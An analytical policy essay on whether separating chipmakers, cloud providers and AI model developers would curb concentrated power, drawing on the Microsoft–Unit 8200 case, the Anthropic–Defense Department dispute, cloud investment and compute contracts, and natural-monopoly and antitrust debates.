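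On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported allegations that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Amnesty International identifies it as Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, and says the system could replay and analyse millions of calls. Microsoft (2025) said that its standard terms prohibited this use, and it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

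On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that investigators had relied on Microsoft's own records and had not opened the customer's content. Those records included evidence of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He also acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments to customers.

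Microsoft learned what its customer was doing only from journalists, and then took seven weeks to act. That might be fast enough to end a continuing abuse, but not to stop a coup. Microsoft also cut off only some services. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel and, according to Amnesty, still supplied the defence ministry with other products.

Microsoft was able to refuse because it and its customer were separate organisations. Its integration did not prevent the refusal, and it allowed one management to withdraw storage and AI services together. If separate companies had supplied the cloud and the models, each would have made its own decision, and either might have continued its service.

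### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the closest of the three to the situation that worries Forethought. It began over limits on how the department could use Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The terms for the department's use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

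At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors that "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

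Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott it. She noted that the department could still choose another AI vendor.

The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority accepted that the company's intentions might be noble but thought them irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing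 that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, an American news report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva.

The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full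 court to grant the request, because that court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic lost the department's business by refusing, but gained no control over how the department used the models it already had. Judge Lin found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it had no means to "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it was running on the department's systems. A delivered model is therefore much like a delivered chip, and the supplier's remaining leverage is over the next version. The government's concern also shifted toward the next version during the lawsuit. It first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, and later focused on the risk that the company would supply a sabotaged replacement.

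The department could also replace Anthropic, though not instantly. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the time the department cut ties with Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, says that the military still used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. By 20 November, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, was telling CNBC that the department did not use Claude for war activities.

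The dispute also showed that separate ownership could let a government punish a developer for refusing by threatening its suppliers. The four companies that rent computing power to Anthropic all sell to the US military. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings would have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, though a preliminary court order blocked it. A developer with its own chips and data centres would be less exposed to this pressure, but a plotter would then have fewer companies to persuade.

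### The objection that nobody elected the supplier

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and said that the president and the American people should decide such matters, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supported the Pentagon, made a narrower argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). Thayer wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that an essential AI vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

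Michael claimed that Anthropic had gone further by saying in a negotiation that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that Amodei has also said he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI companies.

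The objection is serious. A supplier that nobody can replace could stop a coup, but its veto is hard to justify because it could also obstruct an elected government for commercial or partisan reasons, or threaten to withdraw its service unless it got the regulation it wanted. The power to refuse is weaker than the power to command, since a company that withholds its AI cannot make anyone fight, though the difference might be small in a war.

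Competition within each layer partly answers the objection. Suppose that each supplier would accept 90 per cent of ordinary government requests and 10 per cent of requests to help with a power grab. With three suppliers in each of three layers, the table shows that 99.7 per cent of ordinary requests would succeed, but only 2 per cent of the dangerous ones would. A single integrated firm would accept 90 per cent of ordinary requests and 10 per cent of dangerous ones. With one owner in each layer, almost no power grab would get the help it needed, but more than a quarter of ordinary requests would also fail. Competition therefore prevents one executive from blocking a government, while a plan that most companies found repugnant would still struggle to get help. This assumes that suppliers can tell the two kinds of request apart and that they decide independently.

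If a government severely punishes the first supplier to refuse it, the others become more likely to agree, which could undermine their independence. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials from Republican and Democratic administrations made a similar argument in October, in support of Anthropic's request for a rehearing. They warned that the ruling would allow any administration to punish companies that fell out of favour, and would discourage developers from adopting safeguards. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the US executive can already impose significant sanctions on an AI company with little justification.

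Legislators could reduce both problems by deciding in advance what suppliers must refuse to do. Forethought recommends that contracts for government AI include rules against helping with a coup, and that governments adopt their own rules for the legitimate use of AI. It considers terms of service more durable when developers enforce them technically, because a leader then cannot remove them alone. If the law required suppliers to refuse to help with a power grab, a supplier that refused would be following a public rule, and a government that wanted to punish it would first have to change the law.

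## Compute contracts and equity stakes that bind separate firms together

Companies with different owners can act as separate vetoes only if they make their own decisions. In the AI stack, they often have reasons to act together. A cloud company may own part of the developer that rents its computers, hold a licence to that developer's models and count on its payments for the next ten years. Neither company owns the other outright, so a law that barred only common control would not affect the arrangement. How far the two would act as one depends on who decides such things as where to run a model, when to release it and whether to slow down.

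### The terms, and who decides

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, is the fullest inside account of these arrangements. The agency can order companies to hand over documents without accusing them of wrongdoing, and it used that power to study three partnerships. According to press reports and company statements, Microsoft invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The companies supplied information up to September 2024. Staff pooled the findings and blacked out many details, so readers often cannot tell which partnership had which term.

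Minority shares usually carry votes, but Amazon and Google took non-voting shares in Anthropic, according to press reports cited by the FTC. Anthropic kept this arrangement when it went public in November 2026. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold shares that generally gain a vote only when sold to an outsider. The founders together control 50.1 per cent of the ordinary votes, and a trust of outsiders elects most of the board.

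Amazon's shares give it almost no say over Anthropic, but Amazon will hesitate to cut off the company's computing power because its stake is worth so much. Hindustan Times puts the stake at roughly 9 per cent, which would be worth about $135 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

A board seat gives an investor a vote on strategy, budgets and fundraising. A consent right is stronger on the matters it covers, because it lets even a small shareholder block a listed decision, such as a sale of the company. The FTC described weaker rights. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. Until July 2024, Microsoft held an observer's seat on OpenAI's board, which gave it access to information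 but no vote. One person also sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

An exclusive cloud contract prevents a developer from choosing where to train or run its models. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider from 2019. At least one partnership also had a parity term, which barred the developer from launching a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. The developer still decided whether to release a model, but its own customers had to wait if the cloud company was not ready.

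Rights to the model itself matter most for decisive capability. Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to core technology, and some let it test or sell that technology. Engineers from one company also worked inside the other, which one respondent called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". Where a cloud company has such rights, the developer can no longer stop a project by refusing to take part, but neither company has exclusive access to the capability.

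Revenue sharing gives the cloud company a financial interest in the developer's sales, but no say in its decisions. Hindustan Times reports that almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first six months of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which bill the customers and keep a fee. If Anthropic withdrew a model for safety reasons, all three would lose income.

Finally, the developers promised to spend billions of dollars on their investors' clouds. Anthropic committed to spending at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. If such a promise takes the form of a take-or-pay contract, the developer must pay for the capacity it reserves whether or not it uses it, and the supplier cannot sell that capacity to anyone else.

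### Money that comes back

When a cloud company invests in a developer that must spend the money on the investor's cloud, much of the investment returns as revenue. FTC staff call this circular spending. At least one cloud company said publicly that different teams handled the investment and the cloud contract, but internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked.

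Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the company's cloud services. If those services cost $3 billion to provide, the cloud company has paid $3 billion for a stake worth $5 billion, a discount that a pension fund could not get. The discount exists only if the computers would otherwise have stood idle. If other customers were waiting, the cloud company gave up $5 billion of sales to them. Microsoft and Amazon both told investors in 2024 that they had less AI capacity than customers wanted, so the discount may have been small in practice.

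Critics of circular deals also object that a supplier's sales figures include money the supplier itself provided, so demand for AI can look stronger than it is. This matters for power as well as for investors, because suppliers that have financed the same few developers would all suffer if one of those developers failed.

The FTC staff identified three areas to watch: access to computing and skilled staff, the difficulty of switching cloud providers, and the cloud companies' access to developers' confidential information. As an example of the second, they noted that OpenAI was apparently still moving its services to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the partnership began. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they left the effect on competition to a fuller investigation. The report is therefore good evidence of the contracts' terms in 2024 but weak evidence of their effects.

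### The deals since then

Since 2024 these deals have become less exclusive but larger. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would hold about 27 per cent of OpenAI's for-profit company, a stake worth about $135 billion according to the Croatian news report *Novi moćan AI savez* (tportal). OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing supply but kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. A further revision in 2026 made that licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell through any cloud. OpenAI can again choose where to run its models, but Microsoft is still a large shareholder and licensee, and OpenAI is still committed to years of spending on its cloud.

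Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may add up to $15 billion if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Part of the financing is a credit line that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to the investment newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors). Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon has capped its stake at 12 per cent and that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's public documents omit the revenue targets. A developer in this position has a reason beyond profit to grow quickly, since slower sales could cost it the next payment.

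Chipmakers have made similar deals. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services and to contract for up to a gigawatt of computing capacity built on Nvidia's systems. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the companies would increasingly be one another's customers. AMD has promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply computing capacity expected to cost more than $20 billion.

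In September 2025, Nvidia signed a nonbinding letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. A month later, AMD instead gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, in stages that depend partly on how many AMD chips OpenAI installs. OpenAI now benefits when AMD does well, and loses part of that benefit if it buys chips from other companies instead.

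Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, goes furthest in acting as both supplier and lender. Rijo describes an agreement that lets Anthropic pay up to $42 billion of chip rent with notes, which are promises to pay later, so Broadcom extends credit without handing over cash. The notes normally carry 9 per cent annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years.

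### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's share offering made its contracts unusually visible. The three cloud commitments in the table come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and the SpaceX figure comes from UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. The Broadcom figure, most of the dates and the exit terms come from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which covers a September draft with smaller Microsoft and SpaceX deals.

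| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It must pay any shortfall |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaks the contract and does not put it right |
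| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161.2 billion | Long-term leases | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | To 2029 | Largely cancellable with 90 days' notice |

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments vary because journalists count different things. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives $900.9 billion for long-term purchases and leases, about half of it due by 2030. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that an earlier estimate of $807 billion mixed firm commitments with possible spending.

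Even Anthropic's firm compute commitments are large relative to its revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $46 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

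Anthropic has more freedom than this comparison suggests. It held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before its share offering, and it owes the three cloud companies money only as they deliver capacity. It has also spread its spending among competing suppliers, so no single one can direct it, though all of them want it to keep growing.

### A ten-year commitment, worked through

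A hypothetical developer has promised to pay one cloud company $10 billion a year for ten years and cannot cancel. It earns $20 billion a year and spends $4 billion on everything except computing, so its annual profit is $6 billion. Training takes up 60 per cent of its computing. The table compares it with a developer that pays only for the computing it uses and cuts that use in line with any fall in revenue.

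| What happens in one year | Profit if it pays only for use | Profit under the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| A rival cloud offers the same service for 30 per cent less | $9 billion | $6 billion |
| It stops training for the year, and sales hold up | $12 billion | $6 billion |
| It withdraws its best model, and revenue falls by 40 per cent | $2 billion | Loss of $2 billion |
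| It refuses a demand and loses a customer worth $5 billion | $3.5 billion | $1 billion |

The committed developer cannot profitably move all its work to the cheaper rival. It would pay $7 billion to the new cloud and still owe $10 billion to the old one, turning its $6 billion profit into a $1 billion loss. Rivals can compete only for its computing above the minimum, which would be $15 billion a year if its needs grew to $25 billion.

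Stopping training saves the uncommitted developer $6 billion but saves the committed developer nothing, because it has already promised to pay for the chips. Another training run on them costs it almost nothing extra. This weakens an important reason to pause, even if the supplier has never asked the developer to hurry. Pausing is still possible. According to a Hindustan Times headline, Anthropic's filing disclosed a month-long pause in AI training.

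Refusing a customer's demand costs the uncommitted developer $2.5 billion of profit and the committed one $5 billion. The customer might be a government that wants the developer to drop a limit on government use of the model. The supplier could also make demands, such as earlier access to an unreleased model. It could not lawfully stop the service that the contract guarantees, which gives the developer some protection that a developer buying compute month to month would lack. But the supplier could withhold extra capacity or the next instalment of an investment.

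These penalties depend heavily on the state of the market. If the developer can sell its spare capacity to other customers, it may lose little by pausing or refusing. Anthropic says that demand for its models has consistently exceeded its available computing, so it could probably have found a use for idle chips in 2026. The same contract would constrain a developer much more in a slump, when every developer had chips to spare.

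The supplier gives up freedom too. Suppose it spent $50 billion building data centres for this customer, and the developer fails after two years with $80 billion still to pay. If the supplier can rent the capacity to others at 60 per cent of the old price, it receives $32 billion less than the contract promised over the remaining eight years, but still recovers its building costs. One cloud company in the FTC study reasoned similarly, expecting to resell the capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. If AI demand collapsed and the capacity fetched only 20 per cent of the old price, the supplier would receive $64 billion less than promised and would not recover its building costs.

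Ignoring interest and running costs, the supplier would therefore gain from any rescue that cost less than the $32 billion it stood to lose. It could cut the price, lend more money or buy the developer. Documents in the FTC study show that at least some of the companies thought a cloud partner might buy its developer, though some were less receptive to the idea. The chance of such a large loss also makes the supplier less likely to use its power to refuse, even if the two companies share no directors and the supplier owns no shares in the developer.

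### The case that this is ordinary finance

Companies that build pipelines and power stations commonly sign long purchase contracts before they borrow, because lenders want to know that somebody will pay. The contract also protects the builder, since once a pipeline runs to one factory, the factory's owner could threaten to leave unless the price came down. A data centre for a frontier developer raises similar problems, and data-centre companies also use long contracts. TeraWulf, for example, has leased about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky site for twenty years, according to capefearadvisors.

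On this view, take-or-pay terms transfer risk in a way that makes it possible to build the data centre, and they do not show that a supplier controls its customer. Developers also gain from the partnerships. The FTC found that cloud companies gave their partners larger discounts than some they advertised, and FTC staff have said that a partnership can be preferable to a merger.

The defence works well for the purchase contract alone but less well for the whole bundle, because a pipeline company does not usually sell a rival product to its customer's customers, own 9 per cent of the customer and have a claim on its technology. Anthropic itself warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own. FTC staff could not tell whether developers could have obtained computing and capital without accepting the other terms. If they could have,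 a rule that banned those terms but left purchase contracts alone would do developers little harm.

### What a separation rule would have to cover

Exclusivity and parity terms are the easiest to ban. Microsoft and OpenAI have already loosened theirs and neither company collapsed. A ban would give developers back the choice of where to run and release their models. Banning investors' consent rights over releases, safety pauses and the choice of suppliers would also do little harm, if investors kept the ordinary protections against a sale or a new share issue on bad terms.

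Shareholdings are harder, because any percentage limit would miss some important ties. A 5 per cent limit would catch Amazon's stake in Anthropic but probably miss Nvidia's. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026, at which Nvidia's $10 billion bought only about 2.6 per cent of the company. A limit on voting shares would miss both stakes, because strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares. Lawmakers would do better to restrict any large supplier's financial interest in a developer, counting convertible notes, rights to buy shares and loan guarantees as well as stock.

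Capping contract length would restore the most freedom to a developer but also do the most damage. In the worked example, a three-year limit would cut the developer's obligation from $100 billion to $30 billion, while the data centres would still cost $50 billion. To recover that cost within three years, the supplier would have to charge almost $17 billion a year before running costs, instead of $10 billion. Otherwise it would have to rely on finding another customer afterwards, and a lender might not accept that risk.

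Two narrower rules could preserve most of the financing. One would give a developer a legal right to resell capacity it does not need, making the commitment more like a transferable lease. The other would let it suspend payments during a safety pause approved by an independent body, with the missed months added to the end of the contract. Suppliers would charge for that risk, but they would still have a ten-year customer to show their lenders.

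Outside investors could replace some of the suppliers' money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its public offering and expected about $26 billion more from companies including AMD, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). The corporate investors would provide roughly a quarter of the total. But Anthropic went public only after years of funding from suppliers, and a newer developer with little revenue could not raise that much from the public.

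Separating cloud companies from model developers would bar a developer from owning data centres, and a short cap on contract length would stop it from reserving someone else's for long. A developer under both rules would have to compete with cloud companies' other customers for computing, at whatever price and in whatever quantity the market offered that year. Whether independent developers could survive on those terms depends on how much a frontier model costs and who else can pay for it.

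## Whether model development would concentrate again after a split

A frontier developer pays for training before it earns anything from a model, and can then serve each extra customer cheaply. An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market at lower cost than several could, and large upfront costs are the usual reason. If model development works this way, the number of independent developers could fall to one or two even after lawmakers separated model development from chips and cloud.

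### Why one developer might be cheapest

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, the first version of their study, Vipra and Korinek (2023) start from the fact that a developer has to pay for computing power, data and skilled staff however few people use its model. A $10 billion model costs $100 per customer if 100 million people use it, but $10 if a billion do. The largest developer can therefore charge less than a smaller rival with an equally good model.

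The same model can plan a holiday and check computer code, so a developer that already sells one service can add another at little cost, which economists call economies of scope. Users' conversations also provide some training data, so a popular model may improve faster, although Vipra and Korinek considered this effect minor. On cost alone, they wrote, a single producer would be best, because a second developer would duplicate the expense of training a model for the same tasks. But that producer would have great market power. They expected a few companies at the frontier and intense competition behind it, where cheaper chips and less specialised engineers are good enough.

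By November 2024 many companies were competing at the frontier, but Korinek and Vipra still saw a risk that only a few would remain. Many online platform markets went through years of fierce, loss-making competition before one or a few companies took over. As frontier models become more expensive, a market of a given size supports fewer developers. Korinek and Vipra suspect this is why three smaller AI companies, Inflection, Adept and Character.ai, gave up much of their independence in 2024. Microsoft, for example, hired most of Inflection's staff and paid the company $650 million for a licence. But the AI market is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra could not say whether it would grow faster than the cost of competing.

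### How a split would change the numbers

In a simple example, developers together have $120 billion a year left after paying to run their models for customers, and that money has to cover training, research and staff. If staying at the frontier costs each developer $30 billion a year, the total supports four of them. If it costs $60 billion each, the total supports two, unless it doubles as well.

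A split that changes the price of compute affects both the pool and the cost of staying at the frontier, because developers need compute to train and run models. Suppose each developer spends $24 billion of its $30 billion fixed cost on compute, and running the models costs the industry another $80 billion. If separation makes compute 25 per cent more expensive and customers' prices stay the same, each developer's fixed cost rises to $36 billion and the pool falls to $100 billion. If it makes compute 25 per cent cheaper, the fixed cost falls to $24 billion and the pool grows to $140 billion.

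| Situation | Margin pool | Fixed cost per developer | Developers the pool supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $120 billion | $30 billion | 4 |
| Fixed costs double | $120 billion | $60 billion | 2 |
| Fixed costs and pool both double | $240 billion | $60 billion | 4 |
| Split makes compute 25% more expensive | $100 billion | $36 billion | 2 |
| Split makes compute 25% cheaper | $140 billion | $24 billion | 5 |

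The example leaves out the possibility of a price war between developers, which would shrink the pool, so the market might not support even four of them. It also leaves out that developers partly determine the cost of staying at the frontier. One with a rich parent can raise its spending until poorer rivals drop out, though separation would take away that parent.

Compute could become more expensive for developers that now belong to a company with its own data centres. Google's Gemini team would rent computing power at a price that included the cloud company's profit, and it would lose funding from Google's other businesses. Korinek and Vipra point out that integration can remove this kind of double markup. The developers of SpaceX's Grok and Meta's Muse would face the same problems. The models that Amazon and Microsoft would give up are behind the frontier, so losing them would not reduce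 the number of leading developers.

Small independent developers, such as Canada's Cohere, would gain most from equal access to the clouds. Such access might also help them recruit, because skilled researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of compute, according to Korinek and Vipra.

The effect on OpenAI and Anthropic is less clear. Their cloud suppliers would no longer compete with them, but equal access could end the special discounts that FTC staff found in cloud partnerships. If the rule also covered shareholdings, both would lose their suppliers as investors. Still, they have large revenues, and Anthropic has shown that it can raise money from the public. Separation could therefore leave them ahead of a newly independent Gemini company, at least until that company found its own investors and computing power.

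### The argument against natural monopoly

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Minnesota Law Review, 2026), philosopher Simon Goldstein and law professor Peter Salib argue that concentration in model development is not inevitable. Their reasons are that rivals can imitate the best models cheaply, newer training methods need little data from users, and a moderate amount of market power may encourage innovation.

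Imitation is cheap partly because training becomes more efficient. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that training costs halve every eight months. Capability also rises slowly with compute, following a power law. They write that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If it takes a thousand times as much, performance is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power 0.1, because 1,000^0.1 is about 2. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would then reach about 79 per cent of the leader's performance (0.1^0.1).

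Goldstein and Salib's main example is V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late 2024. DeepSeek trained it for just over $5 million, and it was much better than OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost more than $100 million. Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that the GPT-4 figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now build a similar model for about $5 million.

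The essay is less convincing when it claims that a developer can cheaply match the world's best model after six months. V3 came out about seven months after GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that Goldstein and Salib pair it with, but the $100 million figure is for the original GPT-4, which came out 21 months before V3. If costs halve every eight months, matching a model after six months costs about 59 per cent as much as the original, and the cost falls to an eighth only after two years.

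A cheap imitation may also satisfy customers without being a check on the leader. A system with 79 per cent of the leader's performance could write equally useful emails and still miss a security flaw that the leader's system finds. Some imitators depend on integrated companies. Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because it earns its money from advertising, and a separation law could cut off that funding. Such a law in the United States would have little reach over Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

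The second feature is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers are easy to check, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Goldstein and Salib argue that developers now compete mainly by building good environments for this practice, which makes user data almost irrelevant. They accept that user data could matter again if models had to learn physical jobs, such as an electrician's, by directing people. Their argument weakens the case for natural monopoly only a little, because Vipra and Korinek never relied heavily on user data, and because practice environments and the compute models use in them are also upfront costs.

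For the third feature, Goldstein and Salib draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that companies innovate most when they face competition but can still profit from their inventions. Four leading developers, followed by low-cost imitators, might be close to ideal for innovation. This is a reason to tolerate having only a few frontier developers, but it does not show that four would remain.

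Goldstein and Salib also compare the roughly $1 billion that GPT-5 may have cost to train with the more than $13 billion of revenue that OpenAI expected in 2025. This comparison makes model development look too profitable, because a developer also pays for experiments, staff and the next model. Tom's Hardware found that most of Anthropic's compute goes to research and development. Goldstein and Salib attribute the developers' losses mainly to such investment, but a company that stopped investing would soon fall behind the frontier, so the investment belongs in the $30 billion in the earlier example.

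Goldstein and Salib's essay is about market power, but the future they imagine allows for other kinds of power. In it, four companies have automated about 6 per cent of the world economy by 2045. Each has revenue of $10 trillion a year, but fierce competition keeps its profit margin to only 1 per cent. Goldstein and Salib say that such companies would have no market power but would be "immensely powerful".

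### The evidence up to 2026

The technical lead has changed hands often. Korinek and Vipra record that Anthropic briefly topped a public ranking of models in March 2024, and that Google overtook OpenAI in August, but OpenAI then regained first place with an update. Writing in 2026, Goldstein and Salib count four companies that could reasonably claim to have had the world's best model at some point in the previous two to three years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

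Open models have stayed fairly close to the frontier. Goldstein and Salib put them about six months behind. The Townhall opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) puts the gap at four months but gives no source. In the November 2024 user ranking, OpenAI's best model scored 1,340 and Meta's open Llama 3.1 scored 1,267, which means users would prefer OpenAI's answer about 60 per cent of the time under the ranking's formula. That is a small gap for a chatbot, but the ranking did not measure skills such as hacking or weapons design.

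An early lead in sales did not stop rivals from growing either. At the end of 2023, ChatGPT and Microsoft's products, which both used OpenAI's models, took 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, while Google took 7 per cent. Anthropic was too small to appear separately in Korinek and Vipra's chart, but its annualized revenue has since reached tens of billions of dollars.

The cost of competing has risen too. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and that spending on leading training runs had grown about threefold a year for 15 years. At that rate, a leading run would cost about $1.2 billion in 2025, close to the estimate for GPT-5, and about $37 billion in 2028. The trend may not last that long, since Korinek and Vipra expect spending growth to slow as AI takes up more of the economy, but a fixed cost of $30 billion is not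 far-fetched.

All of this competition took place under vertical integration or close to it, with cloud companies owning or financing most of the leading developers. Goldstein and Salib emphasise that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which had seemed the obvious winner in 2017. That shows a developer can succeed without owning a cloud, but not that it can succeed without money from a cloud company. The record also doesn't show how many more developers might have emerged if the clouds had been independent. Goldstein and Salib leave vertical integration out of their analysis because they think its effect on market power is hard to predict.

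### Agreements among the remaining developers

Developers can also stay separate but stop making independent decisions. In 2026 several of them proposed coordinating how fast they develop AI. Felstead (2026) had already warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause Anthropic had suggested.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on the industry to slow down while safety research caught up. His plan would first place independent evaluators inside the companies, with access similar to employees'. He also asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported versions of the plan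 the same day.

Amodei needed to raise the legal question because the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, restricts agreements between competitors to produce less. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown could count as such an agreement, and that existing legal protections for joint research cover it only partly. Customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, claiming that the companies' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement. Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and object only to the companies doing so together.

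The request for an antitrust waiver met resistance in Washington. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, since regulation can keep out newcomers. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. By 7 October the request had reached Congress and federal regulators, and Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) described it as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such cooperation needed special protection.

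Existing law allows some cooperation between competitors. US agencies said in 2014 that competitors could generally share technical information about cyber threats, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The Justice Department has offered to meet with AI developers who have specific concerns, and is reportedly considering new guidance. But the 2014 policy does not settle whether competitors may agree on the pace of development or when to release a model.

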